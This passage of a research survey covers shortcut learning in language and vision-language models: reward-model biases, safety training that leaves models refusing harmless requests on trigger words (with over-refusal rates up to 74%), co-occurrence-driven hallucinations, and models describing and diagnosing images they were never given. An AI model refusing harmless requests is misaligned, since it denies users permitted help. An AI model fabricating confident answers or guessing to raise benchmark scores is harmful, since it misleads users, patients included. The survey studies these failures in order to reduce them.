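| PRISM | Length, variety of vocabulary, tone, sycophancy, creativity, helpfulness | Win rate and length |
| DynaCF | Length, formatting, verbosity, tone | None |
| CausalRM | None | Accuracy in mathematics, win rate in dialogue |

By Lamparth and colleagues' standard, DynaCF's benchmark gains can't show whether training on its rewards would introduce a new bias. The evidence for PRISM and CausalRM is stronger because their developers also examined the answers that models gave after training. However, their main results don't cover stated confidence, which rose under the length penalty.

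### Refusals that depend on words and formatting

Safety training can produce similar shortcuts. If nearly every training request is harmful, a model can earn almost the full reward by refusing anything that contains a word like "exploit". It may also learn to refuse only when the usual formatting markers surround a user's message. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, studied both shortcuts in models that reason before they answer. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the models first grew more dependent on the markers, over roughly the first 40 steps. Needless refusals kept rising until about step 100, as the models relied more on individual words.

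DeShortcut-Align first masks each word of a harmful request and measures how much this changes the probability of refusal. GPT-4o then uses the most influential words to write harmless requests, such as questions about defending a system against the same attack. The model loses reward if it refuses these conflicting examples. The method also trains the model to give the same safe answer when it can't attend to the formatting markers, so that it depends less on them.

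The table shows results for reinforcement learning. Needless refusals are averaged over three sets of harmless requests, and the last column gives the share of harmful requests that the models handled safely with the usual markers in place.

| Model | Needless refusals before safety training | After standard training | After DeShortcut-Align | Harmful requests handled safely, standard → DeShortcut-Align |
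|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 1.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 99.9% → 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion | 3.0% | 42.3% | 20.3% | 99.5% → 95.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 12.3% | 34.0% | 18.7% | 99.6% → 98.3% |

Needless refusals fell by 45% to 58%, but the models gave a few more unsafe answers. The refusals were still well above their original level, especially in the 7-billion-parameter model, which refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. Masking identified the sensitive words, so nobody had to list them, but the researchers still had to suspect that words and formatting were the kinds of cue to look for.

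Correcting only one of the two shortcuts again appeared to make the model rely more on the other. After standard reinforcement learning, removing the formatting markers lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests by an average of 6.5 percentage points. When the team added the harmless requests without the formatting correction, needless refusals fell to 28.7%, but removing the markers now lowered the safe-response rate by 12.9 points. With both corrections, the drop was 3.6 points.

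## Hallucination: answers drawn from what often appears together in text

When a language model hallucinates, it often answers without any basis, in the same confident style it uses for well-known facts. Some hallucinations are little more than random guesses. Others are shortcuts, because the model relies on a link in its training text, such as the one between a surname and a country.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

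Nobody can control which names and places occur together in real text, so Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a program to invent 20,000 people for *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. Each has six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. One invented person, Gracie Tessa Howell, was born in Camden, New Jersey, and works at UnitedHealth Group.

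The team trained small language models from scratch on texts that described 10,000 of these people, each in 50 different wordings. The other 10,000 did not appear in the pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about 5,000 of the people who did appear.

Each surname had an assigned value for an attribute, such as a city of birth. With probability ρ, a person received the surname's city, and otherwise the program picked one at random from the full list. At ρ = 0, the surname does not help predict the birthplace. If there were 100 cities, 90.1% of people would come from their surname's city at ρ = 0.9, because the random pick sometimes selects that city too. Every training text was true of the person it described, so the models could not have copied their errors from the data.

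When Wang and colleagues asked about people who were not in the training text, the models gave the surname's city more often as ρ rose, and tended to give it at high values. The team counts any specific answer about such a person as a hallucination, even though a stronger correlation makes surname-based guesses more accurate on average. These guesses would be right for about 90% of new people from the same population at ρ = 0.9, compared with 1% at ρ = 0. But the models give the guesses as facts, and the guesses are wrong for everyone whose family history is unusual.

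There were many conflicting examples. With 100 cities and ρ = 0.9, about 990 of the 10,000 people in the pretraining text would come from somewhere other than their surname's city, which is almost 10%, compared with 5% in Waterbirds. But a classifier can learn to use the bird in a picture of a waterbird on land because the bird is visible, whereas an unfamiliar name contains no better clue than the surname. The model should answer "I don't know" when it has no information about a person, and biographies of other people do little to teach it that.

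### Why a search for uncertainty misses these answers

Many hallucination detectors look for signs that a model is unsure, since this doesn't require knowing the right answer. Wang and colleagues tested several on questions about the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the pretraining text and invented counterparts with different middle names. Some detectors used the probabilities the model gave to its words, one used its attention patterns, and another was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognize hallucinations from the model's internal activations.

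Some detectors did well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ increased, and at 0.9 most were unreliable. The test was hard because the invented people shared a first name and surname with real entries. But the detectors also failed on SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model that the team trained further on the biographies and ordinary web text. That test used random new people as the unfamiliar ones, so similar names can't be the whole explanation.

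A calculation shows why confidence stops being useful. Suppose there are 100 cities and the model has learned the surname link exactly. *Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the cities, and 0 means complete certainty. The last column gives the chance that the model names the surname's city every time when asked the question ten times. The final row is for a person whose birthplace the model has memorized with 99% confidence.

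| Person asked about | Probability of the surname's or memorized city | Entropy (natural logarithm) | Same city ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, ρ = 0 | 1% | 4.61 | almost never |
| Unfamiliar, ρ = 0.5 | 50.5% | 2.97 | 0.1% |
| Unfamiliar, ρ = 0.9 | 90.1% | 0.78 | 35% |
| Unfamiliar, ρ = 0.99 | 99.0% | 0.10 | 91% |
| Memorized | 99.0% | 0.10 | 90% |

At ρ = 0, almost any threshold separates guesses from memorized facts. At ρ = 0.9, a developer who flags every question with at least one differing answer would catch about 65% of the guesses and wrongly flag 10% of the memorized facts. At ρ = 0.99, confidence can't distinguish guesses from memorized facts. The model has no extra uncertainty to detect in this case, because the surname predicts the city that well in its training data.

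Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, likewise point out that entropy fails when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. They recommend also measuring *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This requires questions with known answers, and the result depends on which questions are chosen. On new people from the original population, the surname rule is 90% confident and 90% accurate, so the calibration error is about zero. The error would be large only on a sample with more exceptions to the rule.

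The linear probe also failed, even though it doesn't depend on the model's stated probabilities, possibly because a strongly predictive surname produces much the same internal activity as a memorized birthplace. The result doesn't show that the two are identical inside the model, since a more complex detector might find a difference that a linear one misses.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts a new point's label from similar training points. Labels are +1 or −1. In one region of the data, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time, and in another the labels are random, with even odds. The absolute value of the output serves as the confidence.

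The theorem covers models that fit every training point exactly and still generalize well. As the training set grows, their confidence on new points approaches 0 in the coin-flip region and 0.98 in the predictable one. A detector that flags answers with confidence below a fixed threshold under 0.98 therefore misses the guesses in the predictable region. A method that only memorizes would output 0 for every new point, which would make guesses easy to detect but leave the model unable to generalize.

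In the theorem's setting, training points have a confidence of exactly 1, so a threshold of 0.99 could in principle separate them from new ones. But the gap in confidence comes from the 1% of exceptions and shrinks as the correlation gets stronger. The proof extends to neural networks only in the mathematical limit of extreme width, where they behave like kernel regression, so the experiments are better evidence about actual language models.

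### Training a model to say "I don't know"

In *refusal fine-tuning*, a model's training examples include questions it can't answer, with "I don't know" as the correct response. Wang and colleagues used questions about people missing from the pretraining text. They then measured how often the models answered correctly about 5,000 known people and refused to answer about 5,000 unknown ones. Both groups had the same distribution of names, so the models couldn't learn to refuse certain names.

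As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. The effect appeared in models with about 100 million to 1 billion parameters and was no weaker in the larger ones.

In the paper's more detailed results, the models almost never gave a false answer about a known person, and nearly all the lost accuracy came from "I don't know" responses to questions they should have answered. The models may therefore still have the facts stored but have become worse at determining when to use them. This explanation is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the correlation suppresses retrieval of facts.

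That would make sense if fine-tuning normally teaches a model to refuse when no answer stands out. At ρ = 0, one city stands out for a memorized name but not for an unfamiliar one. At ρ = 0.9, one city stands out for both. Fine-tuning then trains the model to refuse for the unfamiliar name and give a city for the memorized one, although the model's internal evidence for the two looks similar.

Learning to refuse one type of question also didn't transfer to other types. The team trained models on refusals for one to six of the attributes and tested each attribute separately. Learning to refuse questions about an unknown person's birthplace, for example, didn't help with questions about the person's university. A developer would need refusal examples for every kind of fact, and in this experiment even those became less effective as the correlation strengthened.

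The cue can also be the wording of a question rather than a surname. When the team linked question wording to a particular attribute, most detectors did worse and the models refused fewer questions about unknown people. This link is similar to the one Shaib and colleagues drew between sentence patterns and subject areas.

### Word counts and factual errors

The surname models had only one planted correlation. Real training text contains a huge number of them, and researchers had linked them to factual errors before 2025. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) studied four open models with up to 6 billion parameters. Access to the models' training text let them count how many documents mentioned both the subject of a fact and each possible answer.

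The table shows some errors by GPT-J, the largest of the four. The numbers are counts of shared documents.

| Incomplete fact | Correct answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. For the rarest facts, the figure was 95%. Part of that increase is automatic, because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, many wrong answers will appear with it more often. But GPT-J's wrong answers to questions about these facts weren't arbitrary words, since on average they appeared in about a quarter of the documents that mentioned the subject.

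Co-occurrence also often leads to the right answer. A rule that always chose the candidate with the highest co-occurrence count got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did when restricted to the same candidates. Learning these counts can therefore help a model predict text.

Larger models recalled more facts, but their accuracy still depended on co-occurrence, including in a check on GPT-4. Fine-tuning didn't remove the dependence. When Kang and Choi left facts with high co-occurrence counts out of the fine-tuning set, GPT-J learned more of the rare facts in that set but was no better at rare facts outside it. Zhang, Li and Wu found in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that language models fine-tuned on a few texts about new facts tend to learn which words occur together instead of the facts themselves.

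### When one part of a question outweighs the rest

Researchers have since studied which words in a prompt trigger the wrong answer. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give the example of a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but a model may answer "Elton John", who was born in England. "Successful singer" and "El" are strongly associated with Elton John, and the model gives too little weight to "born in New York". Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" even more likely because he wrote songs for the film, although this detail is no evidence that he is the singer.

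Sun and colleagues call such a set of words a *subsequence*. The words must stay in order but needn't be next to each other. The association between a subsequence s and an answer o is

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o appears in the output | s appears in the prompt) / P(o appears in the output)]

If "Elton John" appears in 0.1% of all outputs and in 2% of outputs after a certain subsequence, Ψ is ln 20, or about 3.0. In the simplified theory, the associations of all the subsequences in a prompt add up, and the model hallucinates when the total for a wrong answer exceeds the total for the right one. Adding them assumes that subsequences occur independently, but overlapping phrases don't. The researchers present this part as an intuitive account, not a rigorous proof.

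One method for finding which part of a prompt triggers a wrong answer is to put random parts of the prompt into many new texts and measure how often the same wrong answer returns. A part that produces the error in many contexts is a more convincing cause than a word that seems important in one prompt. This method identified triggers better than standard methods did, and the triggers were consistent with associations in the model's training text.

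*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a related term, *knowledge overshadowing*, for cases where a question contains several conditions, such as "singer" and "born in New York", and a common one suppresses a rarer one. Hallucinations became more frequent as the imbalance between the two grew and as the description of the common condition got longer. Changing how the model selected its words, without further training, reduced hallucinations by 11.2% to 39.4%, depending on the model and data.

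*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the hallucination rate rises linearly with the logarithm of relative popularity. Going from 10 times as common to 100 times as common adds as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000. The rate also rises with the logarithm of model size. Kang and Choi found that larger models recalled more facts overall, but the two findings are compatible because a larger model can learn more facts and still apply a popular pattern too readily to its exceptions.

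Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. For the people, places and organizations in the question and answer, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. They used this ratio as a proxy for ρ, which nobody can measure in real text.

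When asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve was elected to in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong answer's overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785, about eight times the right answer's 0.0099. Adve's name had almost no overlap with either answer (0.0006 and 0.0002).

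Models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often when the overlap was higher. Some of this may be justified, because a high overlap can also mean that a subject is well documented and the answer is right. The detector results are stronger evidence, because on the two smaller models every method got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance at the highest overlap. This is only a correlation, since the researchers couldn't change the models' training data. They tested GPT-5 only for confidence and consistency, and newer models may behave differently.

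### Rare facts and tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation, which requires no misleading correlation. Some facts, like birthdays, are arbitrary. Learning one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so a model that hasn't seen a particular birthday often enough can only guess it. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong, even though they had asked it to answer only if it knew.

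The theory connects writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A language model can act as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The researchers imagine testing this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. If it is wrong on a share err_c of them, the share of errors among the statements the model writes, err, satisfies

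err ≥ 2·err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. If the classifier does no better than chance, err_c is one half, and the model gets nearly every statement of that kind wrong.

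For arbitrary facts, the important number is the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. It estimates how often the next example would be about something new. If 20% of birthday examples are singletons, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions after pretraining. Their exact bound is lower because it also subtracts a term that depends on the size of the data set. With δ = 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

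An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defined facts more loosely. According to *Innovation* (2026), that version counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that isn't there. By that standard, a correct guess about a birthplace that Wikipedia doesn't mention would still be a hallucination. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, and treats "I don't know" as valid.

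A finished product doesn't have to guess, since a program with a fixed list of answers could respond "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive later training because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and none clearly rewarded "I don't know". The survey shows what developers have an incentive to improve, but it doesn't measure how many hallucinations this incentive causes.

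"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests include a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t.

### One question under both explanations

Suppose somebody asks where Daniel Marek Ostrokov, an invented person who isn't in the training text, was born. There are again 100 possible cities. In the first case, surnames are unrelated to birthplaces, as in the theory of arbitrary facts. In the second, the surname determines the city with ρ = 0.9. The table gives the expected scores for naming the likeliest city, if the model's confidence is accurate. "I don't know" always scores 0.

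| | Surname gives no information | Surname link, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the likeliest city | 1% | 90.1% |
| Ten repeated answers | Mostly different cities | Mostly the same city |
| Score if mistakes cost nothing | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | −0.98 | 0.80 |
| Score if a mistake costs 9 points | −8.90 | 0.01 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that maximizes its score names a city in both cases. A one-point penalty for wrong answers stops it from guessing in the first case but not in the second. Even at a 90% confidence target, guessing from the surname raises the expected score very slightly. Better grading can therefore remove low-confidence guesses, but it leaves in place shortcuts that produce confident answers.

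Leaving the link between surname and city in place is reasonable as long as the questions are about the population in the training text, where nine answers in ten are right. Suppose most users instead ask about people from migrant families, for whom the link holds with ρ = 0.2. The city associated with the surname is then right 20.8% of the time, and with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the expected score is −0.58. The model will keep answering because its confidence still comes from the original population. It needs feedback on these people, or an outside source to check.

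The two explanations cover different errors. Rare facts without a useful pattern account for the changing birthdays, and grading helps explain why the model gives a date at all. Co-occurrence better explains a wrong answer that comes back every time and is typical of the subject, such as the Association for Computing Machinery for a computer scientist. It perhaps also explains some descriptions of images that a model never received. Sun and colleagues similarly distinguish errors where one wrong association dominates from errors where no answer has a strong association. Asking the same question several times roughly indicates which kind of error it is, though a consistent answer can come from either a shortcut or a correct memory.

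Many errors have both causes. Because Adve's election is a rare fact, a model can rely on the shortcut instead, and the common link to computer scientists determines which wrong answer it gives. The inequality from Kalai and colleagues also applies to these errors, but the singleton theorem doesn't, because it assumes that every possible answer is equally likely and independent of the answers to other questions.

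Some errors fit neither explanation. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model being poorly suited to counting letters, since language models read text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

Checking answers against an outside source works for both kinds of error because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model gives the Bank of Canada's interest rate as 4.25%. The system looks up the latest figure, finds 5.00% and flags the answer. The check requires a source that covers the fact, which is hardest to find for obscure people.

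### Can more text remove the confusion?

In 2022, some alignment researchers argued that larger models and more text would not solve this type of problem. Their argument is about *causal confusion*, in which a model treats two things that occur together as if one led to the other. In their example, people wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines, but the model has data only on the clothes and the purchases.

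Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time in sunshine and 10% of the time under clouds. In one town, 80% of the people in shorts are out in sunshine, so 74% of them buy ice cream. In a cloudier town, only 20% are out in sunshine, so 26% buy ice cream. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, without labels for the town or the weather, learns that a person in shorts has a 50% chance of buying ice cream, which is 24 percentage points too low for the first town and 24 too high for the second.

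More data from both towns only makes the 50% estimate more precise. If three-quarters of the data came from the cloudier town, the model would learn 38%, which is more accurate for that town and less accurate for the other. Including the town where developers plan to use the model doesn't help unless something in the data identifies that town. Training only on that town would give the right prediction there until the weather changed.

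The mistake matters more when a model acts on its predictions. A shop that relies on the 50% figure might hand out free shorts to sell ice cream. Wearing shorts doesn't make people want ice cream, so the plan would fail even in a town where the prediction was accurate. The researchers thought this was likely to be a problem for language models, because developers train them on fixed collections of text and then use them to make decisions, which can create situations the text never covered. They thought the most important and uncertain question was whether fine-tuning could correct what a model had learned in pretraining.

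One reply is that text also describes causes. Books explain that correlation isn't causation and that hot weather increases ice cream sales, and people also learn most of their science from reading rather than from their own experiments. A model trained on enough text could apply these explanations to new cases. The researchers agreed that models would learn to describe causes but doubted that they would reliably use this knowledge when making predictions.

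The results since 2025 partly support that doubt. Adve's election is on Wikipedia, so it was very likely in the model's training data, but the model still gave the more common association. GPT-5's training data presumably included many warnings about correlation, but its answers still became more confident as co-occurrence increased. Neither result tests causal reasoning directly, since a model could give the wrong society for Adve and still explain correctly why giving away shorts won't sell ice cream.

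The other main reply is that a large model may infer the hidden variable. If a text mentions sunscreen, a beach or the month of July, the model can infer that the sun is probably shining and adjust its prediction, even if nobody labeled the weather. Suppose sunshine and clouds are equally common among the people in shorts, and texts mention sunscreen in 80% of sunny cases and 10% of cloudy ones. A mention then raises the probability of sunshine from 50% to 89% and the prediction for ice cream from 50% to 81%. Scale could help because a larger model can learn to use more and subtler clues, but no model can infer the weather from a text that contains no trace of it.

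The surname experiment can't settle this second dispute. The program chose the exceptions at random, so there was no hidden variable to infer, and the larger models' failure doesn't show that they would miss one if it existed. A fairer test would give each person a hidden family history that determines whether the surname link holds, scatter hints about it through the biographies, and check whether larger models use those hints. Overshadowing increases with model size, which is some evidence that scale alone doesn't remove false patterns, but that work measured factual mistakes, not whether models had inferred a missing cause.

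Refitting the last layer worked on Waterbirds because the network already represented the bird. Refusal fine-tuning is harder when surnames strongly predict birthplace, because it must train the model to distinguish recalled facts from good guesses. If Ostrokov's birthplace was never in the training text, reweighting can't supply it. At best, fine-tuning could produce a model that gives the city as likely based on the surname, or answers "I don't know."

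## Image questions answered from the text alone

A *vision-language model* takes an image or video along with text, so it can usually find the answer in the picture, unlike a language model that has only a surname to go on. But it can still answer from the wording of the question, as in the example of the model that calls a green banana yellow. Multiple-choice options can also give clues, for instance when a question about an X-ray lists one disease that is far more common than the others.

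Ordinary training may do little to discourage this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the lowest average loss a model can reach with the image and without it. The difference is

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q, V)

where A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. This is how much uncertainty about the answer the image removes once the question is known. If 90% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow, the rest are green and the photograph always settles the matter, ignoring the image costs 0.47 bits per question. If 99% are yellow, it costs 0.08 bits. More photographs from the same source don't change these numbers.

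In a *blind test*, a model answers the same questions without the images. If it does better than guessing, it must be using the text or remembering the test. This doesn't prove that the model ignores images when it has them, because it might use the wording only when it has no image.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, a 2026 preprint led from Stanford University, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and license plates, and gave them to models without the images. They call it a *mirage* when a model describes visual details without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image is missing. They tested 12 models, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*. These included versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which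 now have successors.

On average, the models produced mirages, describing images they had not been given, more than 60% of the time. When the team added a common test instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", the rate rose to 90% to 100% for most models. For example, Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

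The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Many of these diseases needed urgent follow-up, such as melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. The test covered only one model. Its prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, which probably encouraged a diagnosis, but a real system could send the same prompt when an upload fails. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model favors disease because of its training images, since people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy.

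In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured similar mirage rates, from 57.3% to 75.0%, in 14 models across ten subject areas.

### Test scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues then tested four models on six standard benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest for medical ones.

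These percentages make the models look more dependent on text than they are, because they include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model with 70% accuracy on such questions would still get 50% right by guessing at random, which is 71% of its original accuracy. The table gives accuracy with and without images on three other benchmarks, using the paper's counts of questions answered correctly without images.

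| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1, with → without | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 61.5% → 43.8% | 63.5% → 44.9% | 68.8% → 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 65.5% → 43.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 77.8% → 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 76.0% → 47.9% | 68.0% → 49.6% | 81.0% → 44.6% |

Without the images, every model still scored better than guessing. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy, or 57% after subtracting the guessing rate from both scores. Gemini-3-Pro kept 47%, or 25% after the same subtraction. The preprint claims that in every case the models' accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added, but by its own counts, this is not true for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

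Instructions also affect how well a model answers without the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They think the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as though an image were present. Accuracy might also have fallen because the model became more cautious when told to guess. Either way, a developer who screens questions with a "take your best guess" instruction will miss some that a model can answer without the image.

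To test how much the wording reveals, the team trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. The model ranked first on the held-out test, ahead of all the large multimodal models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the classifier that labeled sentence pairs after reading only the hypothesis, it succeeded without part of the input the task was supposed to require. Because it was trained on this benchmark's style of question, its score reflects patterns in the questions much more than knowledge of radiology. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that designers use this kind of training to expose shortcuts in their own tests.

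Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks above. Lucky guesses could account for many of those deletions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, even if the wording contained no clues.

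The cleaned benchmarks are also unusually hard, because they keep the questions whose wording misleads the models. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA with the images, which is worse than guessing. A model that gave the same answers with and without images would score zero on this benchmark. The low score is therefore consistent with a model that makes little use of the images, but the selection of questions also lowered it.

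Removing clues from the text may not prevent all mirages. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that some mirages come from patterns in the text, while in others the model builds an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to separate answers that hardly changed when the image was removed from answers that depended on it. The classifiers worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions give few clues. However, an answer can also stay the same because the model's guess without the image happened to match what the image shows. The team left a causal test of the two types of mirage to future work.

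### A shortcut beside the video, or in place of it

A model can learn to use the text more without using the visual input less. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, found both outcomes in one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They fine-tuned it on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of simple actions. Each question asked which action a clip showed, with options such as moving an object left or moving it right. They then tested the model on new clips from the same collection and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos, questions and options.

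| Test | Model | With video | Text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | Before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 19.3% | 29.8 points |
| Something-Something v2 | After | 89.6% | 49.8% | 39.8 points |
| Perception Test | Before fine-tuning | 61.1% | 21.3% | 39.8 points |
| Perception Test | After | 61.1% | 38.3% | 22.8 points |

The last column estimates how much the video adds. This estimate grew on the familiar collection, so the model gained more from the video there even as it learned a shortcut. On Perception Test, accuracy stayed the same while text-only accuracy rose by 17.0 points, so the shortcut replaced part of what the model had drawn from the video. A developer looking only at accuracy would have missed this change.

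Some of the 17.0 points may not reflect a learned shortcut. Perception Test questions have three options, so guessing gives 33%. The original model scored 21.3% because Shin and colleagues had removed questions it could reliably answer blind. A model that guessed differently would return to about 33%, which accounts for up to 12 points. The model's confidence is better evidence of a shortcut. When the model answered without the video, fine-tuning reduced the spread of its probabilities over the options from about 82% of the maximum to 33%, so it often strongly favored one answer.

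Although accuracy did not improve on this test, fine-tuning raised it on four of five other unfamiliar benchmarks, by as much as 11.8 points, and lowered it on the fifth. Text-only accuracy rose on all five.

### Why filtering the questions failed

Before training, Shin and colleagues asked the original model every question three times without the video, shuffling the options each time. They discarded the questions it got right all three times, about 10% of the training set. The shortcut still formed, appearing in the first pass through the data, with as few as 1,000 questions, and in all seven models they tried.

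The filter removes clues that the original model can already use, but it leaves others that the model can learn through fine-tuning. The researchers don't identify those clues, though the way they built the answer options suggests one. They grouped similar actions into 16 families. In eight of these, only two actions can be correct, such as opening and closing, so the researchers added two options that are always wrong to make four. A model that learned to rule out the added options could guess correctly half the time on these questions. Based on the published counts, that alone would raise text-only accuracy on the whole test from about 26% to 36%. It can't be the full explanation, because the model reached 49.8%, and text-only accuracy also rose after fine-tuning on two collections with freely written options.

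Shuffling the options during training barely helped, because the clue was in their wording and not their position. The researchers' own method, VETO, restricts how fine-tuning can change the model. It first runs the original model on 400 questions without videos and records the activations entering each adapted layer. It then finds the main directions in these activations, which make up about 7% of the available directions but carry 95% of the activity. If the columns of U are those directions, VETO replaces each layer's accumulated weight change ΔW after every training step with

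ΔW(I − UUᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. Fine-tuning therefore can't change how the layer responds along those directions, though the model keeps whatever it could already do with text. GRASP, the method tested on insecure code, also blocks part of an update, but it looks for the shortcut in the weight changes from an earlier round of fine-tuning.

With VETO, the model reached 89.2% on Something-Something v2, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Its text-only accuracy was 25.3%, about what guessing would give. On Perception Test it scored 64.3%, 3.2 points above the original model, and text-only accuracy rose by 4.9 points, compared with 17.0 under ordinary fine-tuning. VETO also beat ordinary fine-tuning on the other five unfamiliar benchmarks. Blocking the same number of random directions, rather than the ones VETO chose, did not suppress the shortcut.

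VETO works without a description of the shortcut and adds about 6% to training time. But it blocks new ways of using the text even when they are valid, so someone has to decide that any new use is unwanted. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions.

### A grader who checks only the final answer

Reinforcement learning on image questions usually rewards only a correct final answer, as it does on text questions. In the common method that *MIRL* (2026) describes, the model gives several answers to one question, and each earns a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

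Suppose a model gives eight answers, four based on the image and four on the wording. If the wording suggests the right answer, all eight earn 1 point and every advantage is zero, so the model doesn't learn which basis to prefer. If the wording is misleading, the four answers based on the image have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The model therefore learns to prefer the image only from examples where the wording is misleading.

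Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained models with this reward but without any visual information. When tested with images, a model with 3 billion parameters improved roughly half as much as one trained with images, and a model with 7 billion improved nearly four-fifths as much. They then built scenes in which the question never named the target, so the model had to find it in the image. For these scenes, training on gray canvases instead of the real images produced almost none of the improvement. Training on the real images with a caption that gave away the answer cut the improvement by nearly two-thirds, although the reward was unchanged.

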